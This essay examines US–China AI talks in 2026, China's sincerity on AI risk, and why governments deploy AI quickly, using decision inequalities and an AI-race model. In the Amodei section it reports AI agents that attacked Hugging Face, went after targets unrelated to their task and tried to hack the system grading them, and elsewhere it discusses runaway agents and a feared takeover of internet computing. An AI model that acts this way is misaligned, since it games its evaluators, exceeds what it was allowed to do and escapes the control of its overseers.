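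The first row matters least, and the last matters more because Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to keep people involved in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying both that humans are involved in "any military decisions" and that no "major military operation" begins without a person. The second version would allow an army to let a drone choose and attack a single vehicle by itself, which the first would forbid.

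Neither version appears in a written statement from the meeting, according to VOA. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese report, says Xi called for coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention armed forces. Bessent may have reported a real understanding that Beijing preferred not to publish, or he may have made a general remark sound like a commitment. The Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons covered much less, but both governments confirmed it.

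The next working session was due on 27 November, with preparations running through the trade talks, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. It is unclear whether the session took place or what it covered. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that the dialogue would move forward there, so the leaders' conversation on 19 November may have been the month's main exchange. Three days before the planned session, the law scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese outlet Caixin (2026) that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would be harder for Washington than for Beijing, because China already has pre-release requirements and Trump has ruled out mandatory licensing.

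Ten days before the session, neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, suggests that an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. Triolo also points out that each government would first have to require its own companies to report incidents, which the United States does not do.

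### Whether the concern is sincere

A sceptic can explain all of China's AI diplomacy without assuming that China fears catastrophe. China trails the United States in advanced chips, and Bessent says it is probably many years behind. A trailing country loses less from a general slowdown than the leader does, and gains a reputation for responsibility by asking for one. Moving AI discussions to the United Nations, where China has many allies, would also dilute American influence. A trailing power would make the same speeches whether or not it was worried, so the speeches are little evidence of whether China is worried.

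The domestic texts are better evidence. In 2024, long before this dialogue existed, the standards committee was already writing about AI that competes with humans for control, and the emergency plan is addressed to Chinese officials, whom the government would gain nothing by bluffing. The committee did publish its framework in English as well as Chinese, so it had foreign readers in mind too. But the party has its own reason to fear uncontrollable AI. It tries to supervise every newspaper and large company, so it probably worries about software that ignores instructions. Its interest in political control overlaps with protection against runaway AI, and it can sincerely fear runaway AI and still use that fear to bargain.

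The concern looks weaker where it conflicts with industrial policy. The framework warns about the abuse of open models because nobody can recall a model once its weights, the numbers that make it work, are public. DeepSeek and Alibaba have still published the weights of strong models, which has greatly benefited both the companies and the country, and the government has encouraged open-source AI. There is also no public record of the PLA giving up a capability for fear of losing control of it.

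That last point would be stronger if the PLA published more. In the United States, Anthropic's lawsuit brought Pentagon emails into open court, congressional auditors questioned ten project officials, and anonymous sources told CNN about the ship. China has no comparable courts, auditors or press, and nobody has asked its serving security officials how likely they think disaster is, as the Institute for Security and Technology asked Americans. If a PLA analyst had nearly caused a clash with a false AI report, outsiders would probably never have heard about it. The absence of known Chinese incidents or refusals to deploy is therefore poor evidence of how cautious China is.

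The incident channel could produce better evidence than either government's speeches. A Chinese official who used it to report an escaped Chinese model before any American had noticed would accept embarrassment and reveal something about the model's abilities to get help containing it. The same would be true of an American official who reported an agent the Pentagon had deployed.

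## Why a government that sees the danger may still deploy quickly

In Washington, London and Beijing, officials have warned about advanced AI while their colleagues have bought more of it. Five explanations could account for this. Officials may not know of the risk, may think it very small, or may accept it because a rival's lead seems worse. They may want caution that their institutions cannot carry out. Or the people who gain from fast deployment may not be the ones who would be harmed if it went wrong. The remedy depends on the explanation, since a better briefing would help an official who doesn't know of the risk but not one who knows of it and fears a rival's lead more.

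### Five explanations

The officials who approve an AI deployment may not know about a risk that others in their government understand. Companies often disclose incidents late, and an official who approves a chatbot for two million people may never hear how an AI agent behaved in a laboratory. Even the developer may not know everything its model can do, because the science is young. If ignorance explains the quick deployment, officials would decide differently once they learned of the risk.

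Other officials may have heard the warnings and judged the risk to be tiny. That judgment can be reasonable, since no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, the runaway agents of 2026 did little lasting damage, and most systems that agencies deploy are far less capable than those in extinction scenarios. But a 1% chance of killing 10 million people is an expected loss of 100,000 lives, so an official needs an estimate well below 1% to justify ignoring the danger.

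An official can also believe every warning and still choose to deploy quickly, because delay is dangerous too. If a hostile state would gain decisive power by leading in AI, a country that slows down alone may avoid an AI catastrophe but make that state's dominance more likely. Baker reasoned this way when she approved the network-defence agent despite putting the risk at 5%.

Leaders may want caution but fail to get it, because they need skilled testers, agreed methods and someone with the authority to refuse. When several offices share the responsibility, each may assume that another has checked. In the foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, Reiner and Shanahan write that practitioners have largely reached the right verdict on AI, but that this has not been enough to produce progress in the institutions that must act. Weak institutions probably delay testing more than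 deployment, because a commercial chatbot arrives almost finished, whereas the government has to build its own capacity to test one. This would explain how a chatbot can be deployed quickly even though the Pentagon has struggled for decades to field new technology.

Finally, the people who decide may gain from speed without bearing much of the loss. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this for companies. Each company gains commercially by arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed adds, because a catastrophe would ruin its competitors too. In the model, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts,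 and they assume a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed.

An official who fields a system early gets the credit this year, while the harm from a catastrophe would fall on everyone, perhaps in a successor's term. Officials would suffer too, so they have a reason to count some of the loss, but not all of it.

### The case for being first

Jay Clayton, the intelligence chief who leads the Super Intelligence Force, has publicly defended speed. "The risk of not being first is high," he said, according to Townhall. He argued that coming second increases both known and unknown dangers, "particularly from our adversaries", and that being first would leave the country better placed to deal with them. He is making two separate claims, that a rival's lead would be dangerous in itself and that leading makes AI safer because the leader learns of each hazard first and can prepare for it.

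Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's digital and AI chief, rejected a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament". The comparison is strongest when a rival keeps its weapons and nobody can verify what it is building, because a country that disarms alone then gets no restraint in return. But MeriTalk reports that Stanley also said American technology companies are ahead and are "going to stay ahead". If he is certain of that, the United States gains very little from extra speed.

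A government may deploy quickly because it fears a rival's lead. Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Treasury Secretary Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter", as *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express notes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the arguments behind such statements. AI might neutralise an enemy's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making missile defence nearly perfect. Some writers think the first state to build superintelligence could take over the world, but others doubt it. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could frustrate even a superintelligence, and some analysts expect any advantage to be short-lived because spies would copy it.

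Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that China accepts having somewhat weaker models and hopes to win by putting them to work sooner, in robots, drones and missile targeting. On this view, a brilliant American model that only answers questions in a data centre would be worth less than a mediocre Chinese one in the field. This is a better reason for the Pentagon to adopt AI quickly than for companies to develop it quickly. The post concludes that safety rules for developers would cost too little to change who leads.

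### The case for slowing down

Some of the most prominent calls for restraint in 2026 came from inside the industry. That summer, over 1,000 researchers and engineers at frontier AI companies signed an open letter warning that development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Signing a letter is easy, but the signatories know the technology and many of them profit from its progress, so they had less reason than most to exaggerate.

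In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in September for changing his own mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development, which could outpace people's ability to control it. He also wrote that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved as a fanatically devoted collective, going after targets unrelated to their task and trying to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

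Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. The models of 2026 misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so he believes an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed placing outside evaluators in every frontier company, then coordinating the pace among democracies, then negotiating with authoritarian governments.

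He shares Clayton's main premise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he rejects a complete pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants any slowdown to leave the United States ahead of Beijing, and he supports export controls on advanced chips to keep it there. He and Clayton therefore disagree less about whether a Chinese lead would be bad than about how much of its lead the United States can give up for safety.

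Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and bars any new model that advances the frontier from helping to develop later ones for 14 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The six-week delay is a credible sign of concern because companies in this industry are often only months apart, although an outsider cannot tell how ready Anthropic was to begin in November.

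His critics object on opposite grounds. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the company in the lead design the remedy. A company that is ahead and preparing to sell shares has obvious reasons to like rules that keep every company in its current position. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that careful engineering and moderate caution will not make the risk acceptable, so even a well-run Anthropic would be racing towards something unsafe.

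Rendall and colleagues go further than Amodei in questioning the race itself. They argue that a country that races may lose the race, frighten its rival into war, or lose control of what it builds. They also see little sign yet that China is determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right about China, American speed could turn it into the competitor that American officials cite as the reason for moving fast.

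### The choice as an inequality

An official who accepts that both dangers are real can compare them. Speed is better if:

(fall in the chance that a rival leads) × (loss if it does) > (rise in the chance of catastrophe) × (loss if it happens)

Suppose moving fast would cut the chance that a rival leads from 40% to 25% but raise the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 5%. The 15-point reduction is five times as large as the three-point increase, so moving fast is preferable unless catastrophe is at least five times as bad as a rival's lead.

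That assumes the rival does nothing in response. If it speeds up too, most of the advantage disappears. If the gain shrinks from 15 points to three, for example, the break-even ratio falls to one, and deploying quickly is a mistake for anyone who thinks catastrophe is worse than coming second. If the rival's faster deployment also adds a further three points to the chance of catastrophe, the ratio falls to a half.

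The other explanations change different parts of the same calculation:

| Official's situation | Points gained on the rival | Points added to catastrophe | Speed preferred unless catastrophe is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs both dangers; rival does not react | 15 | 3 | 5 times as bad |
| Weighs both dangers; rival speeds up too | 3 | 3 | Equally bad |
| Thinks the added risk is tiny | 15 | 0.1 | 150 times as bad |
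| Counts only a third of the catastrophic loss | 15 | 3 | 15 times as bad |

An official who has never heard of the danger leaves it out of the calculation. Where institutions fail, deployment may go ahead even after officials have weighed the danger and decided on caution.

The 15-point gain is invented, but some analysts have tried to estimate how much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind without American advances to follow. Chinese companies learn from their rivals' outputs, buy the same training materials later at lower prices, and pick up published or stolen techniques. If American companies held back each new model for six more months, Chinese companies would have older models to learn from,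 so the gap might hardly change. Limiting the computing power that American companies use for research would shrink the lead more, but probably not eliminate it.

If this argument is right, the gain from speed is smaller than officials assume. But the argument depends on Chinese companies continuing to imitate, and an American slowdown would give them a stronger reason to stop imitating. The estimates also concern the best models, so they do not show who would be ahead in using AI on a battlefield.

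The inequality is most useful when applied to a particular safeguard. Suppose a week of testing would remove a fifth of the added catastrophic risk, or 0.6 percentage points, and raise the rival's chance of leading by 0.1 percentage points. An official should skip the test only if a rival's lead is more than six times as bad as a catastrophe, which hardly anyone believes. Fear of China can justify deploying much faster, but not skipping safeguards that cause almost no delay.

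### A model of the race

The inequality treats the rival's behaviour as given. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens when every competitor makes the same calculation. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

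A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity is therefore the inverse of the ratio in the inequality. Someone who thinks catastrophe is five times as bad as a rival's lead has an enmity of 0.2.

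When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and the cut makes those victories more dangerous. The two effects balance at a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. Safety falls as enmity rises because losing is worse. It also falls as more teams join, because a team that seldom wins has less to lose by making its own victory risky.

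The equations in the paper give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the danger because teams can see when a race is close. If every team can see all the capabilities, the leader's level of safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, so a leader with a competitor just behind takes almost no precautions. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low. However, when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams makes disaster less likely because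 a weak and reckless team is less likely to win.

The same result partly supports Clayton's claim that being first makes AI safer, since a leader with a large lead can take more precautions without falling behind. But a leader that got ahead by skipping tests has already given up some of that safety, so the lead needs to come from advantages such as better chips or researchers. This favours Amodei's combination of export controls and slower development over speed for its own sake. The result also does not count against the US–China incident channel, because the model deals with information about the teams' capabilities. Governments that tell each other about escaped agents are sharing information about the hazard, which could make both more careful.

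Several of the model's assumptions fail for states:

- Governments mostly do not build frontier models. They buy them from companies that are racing one another, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concedes that the real contest may include private firms and smaller states as well as the two powers it models.
- The race in the model ends once, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Armed forces deploy system after system, and the country in second place can start a war by accident.
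- A disaster is equally bad for everyone, an assumption that *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) also points out. An AI error in a regional conflict might devastate one country and spare its rival.
- Every precaution slows a team down. Some precautions help armed forces adopt AI, because soldiers are more willing to use a system that works reliably.
- Each team decides as one person would, which rules out institutional failure from the start.

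Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, adapt the model to two states that must either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. They allow the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the value of winning. If both states think the harm would be great enough, pausing is in each one's own interest. If both think it would be low, they race, even though each may expect ruin. In between, both may prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the country behind it races to catch up. Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. Its conclusion is still narrower than the institute's call for a ban on superintelligence, because it depends on how much harm governments believe a catastrophe would do.

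The New Indian Express article uses this model to criticise Amodei, who in its view expects China to sprint and relies on chip controls to keep China from succeeding. It adds that treaties work best on things outsiders can count. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. A government that wanted a joint pause might still race because it could not check that the other side had stopped.

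### What each explanation predicts

The five explanations lead to different expectations about what officials say, write and pay for.

| Explanation | Surveys | Orders | Contracts | Testing budgets | Reactions to incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They do not know | Few see a danger | Silent on catastrophe | No dispute over safety | Small, by oversight | A sharp change once they learn |
| They think it very small | Low estimates | Aimed at ordinary faults | Cheap safeguards left out | Small, by choice | Little change |
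| A rival's lead looks worse | High estimates, and greater fear of rivals | Speed, with every quick safeguard | The best models, whoever makes them | Large, so that speed is safer | Repairs without delay; talks with the rival |
| Institutions cannot deliver caution | Worry, and little faith in agencies | Strict words, missed deadlines | Safety clauses that nobody enforces | Approved but unspent; empty posts | Reviews that lead nowhere |
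| Those who gain do not bear the loss | Deciders less worried than others | Voluntary for industry; rewards for speed | Costs for suppliers who object | Cut, because the savings are visible | Measures weaken when industry objects |
| **American record** | **Wide worry about control, lower estimates of catastrophe, little faith in institutions** | **Speed with deadlines; tests without them** | **Anthropic excluded over its limits, but Mythos kept** | **Pentagon test office halved; CAISI small** | **New dangers named; voluntary measures; no order to retest models in use** |

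Ignorance does little to explain why the top of the American government would deploy AI quickly. By the autumn of 2026, the White House had asked companies to prevent unintended hacking, and its task force had met to discuss runaway agents. Ignorance is a more plausible explanation lower down, among the project officials who could not say whether anyone would monitor their systems.

The belief that the risk is very small fits more of the record, including the omission of cheap safeguards and the president calling AI fears a hoax. It fits less well with his decision to have the National Security Agency measure dangerous cyber capabilities in secret, unless he thought misuse was likely and loss of control far-fetched. The survey can't test this explanation directly because it doesn't separate out policymakers' answers.

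Fear of a rival matches what officials say and explains why agencies kept Mythos. But if it were the only motive, the Pentagon should have expanded its testing, since good tests let a country move fast with less risk. Instead, it halved its independent test office and gave up Claude, a model its leaders admired, over contract terms. One could fairly defend dropping Claude by arguing that an unreliable supplier also endangers the country's lead, but that argument doesn't explain the cut to the test office.

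Weak institutions explain the empty posts in the Responsible AI Division and the Pentagon's failure to carry out recommendations it had accepted. But they do not explain deliberate decisions that took effect at once, such as Trump's decision to rescind the rule against using high-impact systems that fail their tests.

The idea that some people gain from fast deployment while others bear the losses is consistent with the metrics that reward managers for deploying quickly, and with the White House's decision to shorten early access to new models after industry executives complained. It can also explain why several of the companies with the most to gain asked for a slower pace in September, a request Trump refused. Gan's model predicts such requests, because each company would be better off under a common rule but still races without one. The model also predicts that the White House Accord will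 not slow development, because the accord provides for safety audits but leaves each company's reward for speed unchanged.

In two cases, the record fits equally well with officials thinking the danger is tiny and with officials putting the companies' interests first. Neither kind of official would require developers to report an escaped agent within days. Checking whether officials adopted a safeguard that costs industry nothing would help distinguish the two explanations. For example, they could require a second analyst to check the evidence behind an AI-assisted report before an armed operation. Officials who were only sparing the companies would have no reason to leave out this requirement.

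NSPM-11 and the Pentagon's strategy both demand speed, which is equally consistent with fear of China and with indifference to catastrophe. If China verifiably slowed down, Baker would slow down too, while an official who thought the risk trivial would keep the same pace.
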